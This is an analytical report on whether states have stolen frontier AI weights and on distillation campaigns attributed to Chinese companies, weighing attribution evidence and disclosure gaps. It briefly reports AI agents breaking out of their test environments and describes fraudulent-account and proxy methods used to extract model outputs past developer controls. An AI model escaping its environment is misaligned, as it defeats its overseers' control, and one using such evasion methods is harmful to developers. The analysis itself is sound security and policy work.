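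These groups have a reason to want a model that its developer cannot monitor or switch off. Gizmodo reports that UNC6508 got one by running an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, which gave it free computing power and avoided the records that a commercial service would have kept. The group was also studying how to run open models locally and looking for vulnerabilities in AI models. Stolen frontier weights would offer the same privacy with a more capable model, but a group that can do its work with an open model has less need to risk stealing them.

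## What the lack of a known weight theft shows

By early December 2026, no government, court or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. Confirmation would most likely come from a company statement, a criminal case, a government advisory, a congressional report or a security company's research. Linwei Ding's trial concerned documents, and neither Google nor CrowdStrike has described a state taking a frontier model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI on 20 November. They found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted" from American models, but none of their five headline findings mentions stolen weights. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report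 from around the end of September, that few cases of stolen weights are known. That wording allows for victims such as the healthcare organisation whose models extortionists took.

Leaks by people who received a model legitimately are a separate matter. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the files online. People noticed the leak quickly because the files were public, so it is a poor guide to how soon anyone would discover a theft by a spy who kept the files private.

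### The argument from silence

The argument that states probably haven't stolen frontier weights has two premises: the public would probably know of such a theft, and it knows of none.

The first premise needs testing, because the public would learn of a weight theft only if someone discovered the intrusion, worked out that the weights were taken, and disclosed the theft.

Intrusions can go undiscovered for months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between a break-in and its discovery, called the dwell time, was 14 days across the cases that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, but 122 days for espionage cases. The true figure is probably higher, because the data exclude intrusions that nobody has found. Victims first noticed the activity themselves in only 52% of all cases and learned of it from someone else in the rest.

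*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes suspected China-linked intruders who stayed hidden in American organisations, including technology companies, for 393 days on average. In several cases, the intruders logged in to a victim's internal code repositories with valid passwords and downloaded whole collections of code. They sometimes removed their malware afterwards, and investigators found it only in old backups. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years.

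These cases also show how hard it can be to determine what an intruder took. Many companies keep their activity logs for 90 days. An investigator who discovers a year-old intrusion may be able to establish that someone was in the network, but not how they got in or everything they copied. A developer in that position might honestly say it had no evidence that its weights were stolen.

### How long Salt Typhoon stayed hidden

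Salt Typhoon is a Chinese espionage group that broke into telephone companies and, at some of them, reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. Officials and reporters disagree about when its activity began. An FBI official quoted in Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) traced it back to at least 2019. The NSA and its foreign partners traced it back to at least 2021 in a joint advisory, according to The Washington Times (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) gives a two-year period for the breaches of major American carriers. The dates may differ partly because the sources count different victims.

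The FBI began investigating in late spring or early summer 2024, so the group had probably gone unnoticed for between two and five years. The public learned of the breach from the Wall Street Journal that October. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that officials still could not say in December that the intruders had gone, and that many of the breached systems kept inadequate logs. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says these hackers often take steps to avoid detection.

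But Salt Typhoon was eventually exposed. The FBI had notified at least 600 organisations by August 2025, and an operation of that size gives defenders many chances to spot it. Someone who copied one file from one company would leave much less evidence. However, a leading AI developer should monitor its weights more closely than a phone company monitors an unpatched router, and a terabyte transfer is easier to notice than the theft of a list of phone calls. Salt Typhoon shows that a state can stay hidden for years in important networks, but we can't infer from it how long one would go undetected in a network built to protect a single file.

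### What a developer has to disclose

A developer that discovered a theft could often legally keep it from the public. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, noted in July 2026 that no law in force required AI companies to tell the public when a model escaped its controls, although California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. The law on stolen weights has similar gaps. Data-breach laws cover personal information such as customer records, not model weights. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report certain incidents to the state's emergency office, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to report stolen weights to the EU's AI Office, which need not publish the report.

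Securities law comes closest to requiring developers to disclose a weight theft publicly. Companies listed in the United States must disclose a cyberattack that they judge important to investors, although the Attorney General can delay the disclosure for national security reasons. Privately held developers have no such duty.

OpenAI's handling of its 2023 breach shows what can happen without one. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the company told its staff and board about the breach that April but did not tell the public, partly because no customer or partner data had been stolen. The press did not report the breach until about 15 months later, so a developer can keep a breach quiet for more than a year even when all its staff know. If only a small security team had known, the breach might have stayed secret longer.

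A more recent parallel is the incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. When KQED wrote about them in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any, and KQED warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had had none. By the end of September, according to Alper, Google and Meta had also said they had seen similar behaviour. This suggests that they had undisclosed incidents in July, but doesn't prove it, because some of their incidents may have happened later.

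A government that knows of a theft may also keep it secret. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House investigation drew partly on classified briefings. The investigation also has a classified annex. There is no public sign that the annex describes a weight theft, but its existence means the committees know more than they have published.

Congress may not know much either. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine developers, asking whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for notifying the government of threats (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). The senators probably would not have asked the second question if the law already required companies to report such threats. At the end of September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee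 on China, asked five companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights.

Some people would also have reasons to publicise a theft. It would give officials who want tighter export controls a very strong argument. Anthropic, which also favours such controls, has already published embarrassing evidence of state hackers using Claude. A theft is therefore less likely to stay secret forever, especially if many people know about it.

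### How much silence should change an estimate

The effect of silence depends on how likely a theft was in the first place, p, and on the chance that a theft would have become public by now, q. If nobody announces thefts that did not happen, then

P(theft | silence) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a theft has happened and a 30% chance that the public would hear of it if it had. Both numbers are assumptions. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, 20 have a theft, and the public hears of it in six of those. In the other 94 worlds the public hears nothing, but 14 of them have a secret theft. So if no theft is publicly known, the chance that one has happened is 14 in 94, or about 15%, which is only five percentage points below the original 20%. If the chance of the public hearing of a theft is 80% instead, only four worlds have a secret theft, and the estimate falls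 to four in 84, or about 5%.

| Chance of theft before considering the silence | After silence, if 30% of thefts become public | After silence, if 80% become public |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 60% | 51% | 23% |

Moderate assumptions are enough to produce the lower value of q. If there is a 70% chance that someone discovers the intrusion, a 70% chance that investigators then establish that the weights were taken, and a 60% chance that someone then tells the public, q is about 29%. For q to reach 80%, each step would need a probability of about 93%. Given the dwell times and the weak disclosure rules, 30% seems closer to the truth than 80%, though the figure for a well-monitored developer with talkative employees could be in between.

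A theft from 2023 has had years to become public, but one from last month has had almost no time. The lack of a known theft is therefore better evidence about old models than about the newest ones, which a state would most want.

The lack of a known weight theft is better evidence against many thefts than against one. If each theft had an independent 30% chance of becoming public, a single theft would have a 70% chance of staying secret, but five thefts would have only about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of all staying secret. The thefts would not be fully independent, since the same weak monitoring or classification rules could hide several at once. Even so, routine state theft of frontier weights is harder to believe than a single theft by one state.

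### The argument that states already have the weights

The opposite argument is that at least one of the best intelligence services has probably stolen some frontier weights, because the weights are extremely valuable and these services are very good at stealing valuable things.

The people cited for this view make different claims. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security, argued that the leading laboratories were badly exposed to Chinese espionage and might already be penetrated. It relied heavily on anonymous interviews. Insiders may well know things that outsiders don't, but readers can't check who the interviewees were or what they saw. "Penetrated" is also vague, since it could describe a recruited employee or a hacker reading e-mail, neither of whom necessarily has the weights.

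*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. In it, China steadily steals know-how from a fictional American company, then steals the weights of the company's model in early 2027, and the company notices almost at once. The scenario counts against the claim that states already have the weights, because it places the major theft later and the victim detects it.

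RAND's success estimates are judgements about what could happen, as is its warning that adequate security would need large investments "starting today". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was also describing a possibility when he said after the 2023 breach that a state such as China could just as easily have hacked the company's messaging systems.

More recent reporting suggests that the weakness is real. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a Reuters account of a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026, puts both companies at or just below RAND's SL3, which is not meant to stop a state. The Financial Times cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the story. If the story is right, a state that tried hard would have a good chance of getting in, but it does not report that any state has done so.

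The motive is also open to dispute. In letters quoted by 盧 (2026) in *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施*, the senators compare stealing weights to taking a finished product instead of a blueprint, and predict that Chinese hackers will try hard to do it. But a finished product is worth less to someone who can't sell it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that a state such as Russia would struggle to make money from a stolen model because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. This removes one reason to steal the weights, but it also removes one way to notice the theft, because the developer has no chance to recognise a model on the market if an intelligence service only uses it privately.

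Some spies almost certainly still want the model for their own work. Whether they would run a major operation to get it depends on what else they could do with the same people, and on whether distillation or a free open model would be enough.

An estimate of the chance of theft therefore has to account for effort and luck as well as motive and ability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some state has made a serious attempt, a 50% chance that such an attempt reaches the weights, and a 60% chance that the thieves then get the file out. The chance of a theft is then 18%, close to the 20% used above. Someone who thinks the Gladstone interviews are reliable might prefer 90%, 80% and 80%, which gives about 58%. If a theft had a 30% chance of becoming public, the lack of any public report would lower that estimate only to about 49%. Two people who started at 18% and 58% could therefore agree about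 dwell times and disclosure law and still disagree about whether a theft has happened.

Neither of them should count the silence as evidence of theft, because silence is always at least as likely if there was no theft as if a skilled thief had succeeded. Better evidence would have to come from the developers. Disclosing the attempts that Khanna asked about would be a good start, particularly if the companies also said how far the intruders got and how long it took to notice them.

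## The distillation campaigns attributed to Chinese companies

Accusations of distillation rest on more public evidence than claims of weight theft. Since early 2025, American developers and government agencies have named six Chinese companies. The developers and agencies have published counts of accounts and exchanges, lists of models, and some of their reasons for suspecting each company, but not the underlying records. Some of the dates in the most detailed government document contradict each other.

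### What the developers reported

The accusations began with DeepSeek, whose app became the most popular free one on the iPhone in early 2025. Shortly afterwards, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its technology, and that it had investigated DeepSeek among others. Banning an account on suspicion does not show who held it or whether anyone trained a model on the answers it received.

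OpenAI complained to Congress in a memo in February 2026. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses the memo alongside claims that Google and Anthropic made that month, but gives figures only for Google and Anthropic.

Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. One instruction told Gemini to reason in the same language as the user's question. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred from the breadth of the questions that the purpose was distillation, but it named no company or country behind the campaign. It said that such attempts came from private companies and researchers worldwide. The number of prompts does not point to a large company either, since Muennighoff's university-led team collected Gemini's answers to 59,029 questions for one research project. Google's case is good evidence that people try to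 distil Gemini, but it does not support an accusation against China.

Anthropic gave much more detail in its report of 23 February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence". According to Avcioglu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*, Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter of 10 June to two US senators, and called the alleged campaign the largest known distillation attack on it. Eastland's account of the letter, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, is based on a copy that Bloomberg had seen.

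| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | What tied the traffic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Coordinated accounts with shared payment methods; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, image recognition | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
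| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks that need planning | Press accounts mention only a resemblance to the earlier campaigns |

DeepSeek is the best known of the four companies, but it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February report, while MiniMax accounts for nearly 80%.

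Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June. It averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 for each of the nearly 25,000 accounts. A programmer using Claude could easily send more, so few of these accounts would have looked suspicious on their own. Anthropic's case therefore depends on whether it grouped the accounts correctly.

### What the US government added

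The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Anthropic had reported about 24,000 accounts two months earlier, so the memorandum may partly repeat Anthropic's evidence.

In July Michael Kratsios, who wrote the memorandum, made a narrower claim on the social network X. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, to develop its own Kimi K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that he also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of reaching American models, had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, and had used others in Thailand. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers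 objected to the lack of evidence.

The fullest accusation is the joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It adds StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had named, and lists the American models each company allegedly distilled. The agencies trace DeepSeek's campaign back to at least late 2024 and Moonshot's to at least mid-2025. They place Alibaba's and MiniMax's in late 2025 and say StepFun's ran into early 2026. Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

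Some of these details would be hard to learn from the records of a model's developer alone. The agencies say that Chinese companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers and run quality checks to detect answers that the model's developer has altered. These details and Kratsios's remark about an internal platform suggest that the government has sources inside the companies or their systems, although some of the details could be inferred from patterns in the traffic. If the government has such sources, the advisory does more than repeat the complaints of the models' developers. But its "Attribution" section describes what DeepSeek and Moonshot took without explaining how the agencies know.

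### Tracing requests to a company

Anthropic has explained more about how it attributed the campaigns than the agencies have. It says it used network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same activity, but each of these kinds of evidence can be misleading.

An IP address identifies the connection a request came from. If thousands of requests arrive from a company's office, someone there probably sent them. If the requests go through a proxy reseller, the developer sees only the reseller's address. Investigators then depend on mistakes, such as an account that once logged in directly from the office. Even then, the account could belong to an employee working on a private project. An address at a cloud provider is even weaker evidence, because the provider may assign it to a different customer the following week.

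Resellers' other customers make it harder to tell who is using an account. Lawfare lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the users of Chinese "transfer stations". It also reports that when forged documents fail, some agents travel to poor countries to recruit real people who can pass an identity check in person, so the name on an account may belong to someone who has never used it.

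Anthropic found shared payment methods in the traffic it linked to DeepSeek. Shared payment methods show that one person or business paid for several accounts, but a reseller may use one card for many unrelated customers, and a stolen card leads back to its owner, not the thief. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Assigning all of a network's accounts to a single company would greatly exaggerate the size of that company's campaign.

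Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, such as the account name, the software version or the time zone. Anthropic says the metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the profiles of senior people at Moonshot. This is probably the strongest evidence in its report, since a stranger would have little reason to use these people's details. Its strength depends on which details matched, which Anthropic does not disclose. A work e-mail address would be convincing, but a common surname and a city would not. Someone could also plant a rival's details, though there is no sign that anyone did.

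Timing is weaker evidence. Anthropic says that MiniMax's traffic fitted MiniMax's published product plans, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But ordinary users also rush to try new models, and frequent launches make a chance match with product plans more likely. If a company releases six models a year at regular intervals, a burst of requests at a random time has a 46% chance (24 weeks out of 52) of coming in the four weeks before a launch. Anthropic did not name its own new model or MiniMax's, so outsiders cannot check how close the match was.

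Several clues together are better than one, but only if they are independent. Suppose that 20 companies are equally likely to have run a campaign, and that each clue fits the guilty company but would also fit any innocent one with a probability of 10%. After k independent clues, the chance that the investigator has the right company is

1 / (1 + 19 × 0.1ᵏ)

With three independent clues, the chance is 98%. If all three come from the same reseller's muddled records, they count for no more than one clue, and the chance is only 34%. Confirmation from other developers may not be independent either. Eastland reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation. If Anthropic tells another company which accounts to look for, that company's agreement is not independent confirmation.

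Knowing which company sent the requests does not show what it did with the answers. Requests to grade thousands of answers, or to write out the reasoning behind a finished one, strongly suggest training, but requests for code do not, because programmers use Claude to write code for many purposes. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development as well as for distillation. Using it for software development would break Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, but it would not transfer Claude's abilities to a MiniMax model. Anthropic says that the prompts in the three campaigns differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, but it does not explain how it separated copying from ordinary work when it counted the 13 million exchanges.

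The warning signs the agencies recommend have similar limits. According to Help Net Security, they include accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum usage, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. These signs are good at finding automated or resold accounts, but an honest company that leaves a coding program running overnight could also set off the first two. The agencies advise developers to alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that every customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

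Outsiders can check very little of this. Google published a fragment of one prompt, and Anthropic published an example that approximates the prompts it saw. Neither released logs, account lists or samples of metadata, and the advisory's account of DeepSeek and Moonshot includes none either. Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this material, since logs contain customers' data. An independent auditor could examine the records in confidence, but none of the accusers has announced such an audit.

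### Checking the advisory against release dates

The agencies say in their advisory that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Public release dates show that most of the 12 came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Public release | Models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
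| Between R1's release and the end of June 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Uncertain, because OpenAI sold no models under exactly these names | "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" |

One innocent explanation is that "R1" and "V3" include later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released several successors to V3 that kept the number, ending with V3.2 in December. Answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have helped to train V3.2. But the May update was the last published version of R1, and it came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, so answers from those models could not have helped to train any published version of R1.

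Later versions also do not explain how DeepSeek could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, three months before the model was released. The simplest explanation is that the agencies gave the wrong end date and meant late 2025. They may instead have taken a list of all the American models DeepSeek had used, perhaps including some it only tested, and put it in a sentence about training. The agencies are not known to have explained the discrepancy publicly.

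The dates also weaken the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, published in December 2024. Of the models on the list that can be clearly identified, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available by then, so data from the other identifiable models could not have added to V3's cost.

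The list for Moonshot has different problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run this model on its own machines, without an account or a proxy, so its inclusion is not evidence of unauthorised access. The list also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024. This may be a mistake for GPT-3.5. Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image appear separately, but the first is a nickname for the second.

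MiniMax's entry contains a smaller mismatch. The agencies say it distilled Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. MiniMax released an updated version, M2.1, in December, so the explanation about later versions works well here.

These errors do not disprove the claim that the companies distilled American models. Careless editing could have produced them, and they affect the lists more than the central accusation. But The Next Web called the advisory's detail about each company "unusually specific", and readers may well take such detail as a sign of reliability. The lists are too untidy to support a claim that a particular American model helped to train a particular Chinese one.

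ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026), a Japanese report on the claim about Kimi K3, says that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 16 July, and that some people doubted whether 15 days was long enough for distillation. NDTV quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May.

Fifteen days is far too short to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but it could be long enough to add a final round of training. Fine-tuning K3 on 100,000 answers would take about two and a half days on 1,000 H100 chips, based on the rate at which Muennighoff's team trained its student model and assuming the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Moonshot may also have had longer, because Anthropic's technical document on Fable 5 dates from June. The timing therefore limits what Fable could have contributed, but does not rule out distillation.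 Anthropic's logs could help settle the question, but the company had not commented when ASCII.jp reported the claim.

### How the companies and China's ministries replied

The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter, Moonshot did not respond to Kratsios's accusation, and none of the six responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Companies facing possible sanctions often stay silent whether or not an accusation is true, so their silence is poor evidence either way.

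China's government has replied on the companies' behalf. Its Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against them. A foreign ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

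The Ministry of Commerce also argued that distillation is a normal and neutral technique. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the ministry's July statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). CSET's introduction says the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and also argued that both countries do it. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, but someone confident of the denial would have less need for the argument. Neither addresses the specific claims about false accounts and about metadata that led to the companies' staff.

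The ministry's complaint about double standards has some substance. It said that American companies had reported distilling Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that the American developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to use, while Anthropic bans Chinese companies from using Claude. Thinking Machines and Moonshot may have used the same technique, but of the two, only Moonshot is alleged to have done so without permission. xAI is a closer parallel. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, and the agencies' advisory lists xAI's Grok among the victims.

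The ministry rejects the ban itself. In the fuller statement printed in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, it says some American companies abuse their market position by putting sweeping geographic restrictions and other "unfair terms" in their user agreements. This argument disputes the fairness of the rules but does not deny that anyone broke them, and customers could still have lied to get around unfair rules.

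### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic competes directly with the companies it accuses, which charge much less. Fortune reports prices per million output tokens of $50 for Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Sanctions on these cheaper competitors would help Anthropic keep its customers. In its June letter, Anthropic asked for penalties on those involved and limits on their access to advanced computing, in line with the export controls it already supported. OpenAI and Google have similar commercial interests, and Google also sells distillation as a service to its own cloud customers.

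Anthropic's reports also reflect badly on the company, because they show that it failed for months to keep out customers it had banned. And a developer that publicly accused a rival on flimsy evidence would risk embarrassment if the rival could disprove the accusation. Commercial interest is a stronger reason to question how Anthropic describes the campaigns, and which ones it chooses to publicise, than to doubt that they took place.

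The government has economic and diplomatic interests. The April memorandum came shortly before Donald Trump's planned trip to Beijing, and the advisory came in the same month as further planned talks with Xi Jinping. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration was accusing Moonshot of covert copying while defending open models in general. It suggests that this distinction could allow action against Chinese companies without restricting the open models that American businesses rely on. The accusation is useful for that purpose because it separates Moonshot's Kimi K3 from other open models on grounds other than nationality.

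According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry argued that American security agencies were serving private commercial interests. The agencies' own language gives this claim some support. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged companies to act against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap" with American developers, a concern more about competition than public safety. The ministry has an opposing interest in protecting companies whose models are winning customers abroad and in discouraging sanctions on them.

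### How the wording changes in retelling

Press reports often state the accusations more strongly than the original documents do. The Washington Examiner reported the April memorandum as being about break-ins to American networks. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* names China in its headline, although the memorandum blamed foreign entities "principally based" there.

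The headline of Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, uses "stealing" where the official, Kratsios, wrote that Moonshot had "distilled" Fable. Kratsios encouraged the change by going on to condemn covert distillation "aimed at stealing" American technology.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says the September advisory accuses Chinese companies of distilling models "illegally". In their summary, the agencies say the companies violated terms of use, which is a breach of contract but not necessarily a crime, though opening accounts with stolen cards would be. CyberScoop also calls DeepSeek's V3 model "R3" and dates Kratsios's July post to June. These slips are harmless, but the article makes a more serious error about Beijing's role. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with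 Chinese government awareness", whereas CyberScoop describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by China's leaders.

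## Whether the campaigns were state-sponsored

The public evidence suggests that the Chinese government knew about the distillation campaigns and did little to stop them, but it does not show that any part of the Chinese state paid for, directed or ordered them.

### Degrees of involvement

In 2012 Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed a ten-step scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. It runs from governments that help stop attacks from their territory to governments whose own forces attack together with outsiders. Six of the steps are useful here. Healey was writing about hacking, and the distillation examples are hypothetical.

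| Healey's term | What the government does | What this could mean for distillation |
|---|---|---|
| State-ignored | Knows about the activity but takes no official action | Regulators learn of a company's false accounts and leave it alone |
| State-encouraged | Urges private parties on as a matter of policy | A ministry calls on companies to copy American models |
| State-shaped | Gives them some support | An agency pays for the accounts or supplies false identities |
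| State-coordinated | Suggests details such as targets or timing | Officials divide the American models among several companies |
| State-ordered | Directs private parties to act on its behalf | A ministry hires a company to copy Claude's coding ability |
| State-executed | Uses its own personnel | An intelligence service runs the accounts and trains the model |

A sponsor normally gives some kind of support, so sponsorship in the everyday sense begins at "state-shaped". Encouragement is a borderline case, and it matters whether officials encouraged the campaigns themselves or only the technique.

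International law has a stricter test. Under Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private party's conduct counts as the state's if the party acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. The International Court of Justice had already interpreted control strictly in a 1986 case about the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and armed the rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because the evidence did not show that it controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. By the same reasoning, a government grant to an AI company would not make China legally responsible for the company's fake accounts.

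The argument that the campaigns were state-sponsored consists of four claims, namely that the companies ran them, that the government knew about them, that it encouraged, funded or ordered them, and that it gains from the results. The best public evidence that the companies ran them is metadata that Anthropic says it traced to staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. The best objection is that no outsider has been able to check this metadata. Even Anthropic's complete records would probably contain little evidence about the government's role.

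### What "likely" and "awareness" mean

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI make two claims about what the Chinese government knew. In the summary, they say that six companies extracted billions of tokens "likely with Chinese government awareness". They state the extraction itself as fact, so "likely" applies only to the awareness. Under "Attribution", they say that China's AI sector turned to "a comprehensive distillation strategy", likely with the government's knowledge. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, since an official could know about the strategy from Chinese research papers on distilling GPT-4 without knowing about anyone's false accounts. Neither sentence specifies which part of the government knew, or since when.

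ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, sets standards for their analysis in a directive known as ICD 203. *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80%. On that reading, the agencies left a 20–45% chance that Beijing did not know. Analysts must also explain why they are uncertain and separate their information from their judgements. The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement, and analysts may not state both in one sentence. The advisory's two sentences give a likelihood but no confidence level, so they don't show whether the judgement rests on an intercepted message or on a general view of how China works.

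"Likely" may just have its everyday meaning in the advisory, not the one defined by these percentages. The directive covers analysis by the US intelligence community, which includes the NSA and part of the FBI but not CISA, and the advisory is largely a guide to help companies detect and hinder distillers.

Awareness doesn't amount to sponsorship, because a government can know about a campaign and do nothing. But a government can hardly sponsor a campaign it doesn't know about, so the probability that it knew sets an upper limit on the probability of sponsorship. If there is a 70% chance that Beijing knew, and a 30% chance that it gave support or orders if it did, the chance of sponsorship is 21%. The 30% is an assumption, and the advisory's phrase provides no basis for choosing it.

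There is other evidence that Beijing knew in 2026. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, reports that US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The regulators therefore knew of the accusations, although they may not have believed them. This is close to Healey's "state-ignored" category, unless Beijing has acted in private. The meeting is much weaker evidence of what anyone in the government knew in late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began.

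A month later, the same three agencies used stronger language about a different company. FBI, CISA, NSA and partner agencies' *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) describes Integrity Technology Group as having "links to the Chinese government" and enabling hackers who steal data around the world. The agencies base this on technical evidence from several FBI investigations. In September they had called the AI companies only "China-based". The difference suggests that they had no comparable evidence of a government link, or none they were willing to use, since proof of government direction would have made their warning much more powerful.

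### Encouragement, money and law

The best evidence that the state encouraged the campaigns comes from its industrial policy. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Beijing promotes distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. In January 2026, for example, eight government agencies published a policy package that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industry. But The Straits Times reports that the government documents do not instruct companies to distil American models. A factory could follow this policy by distilling a Chinese model with its developer's permission.

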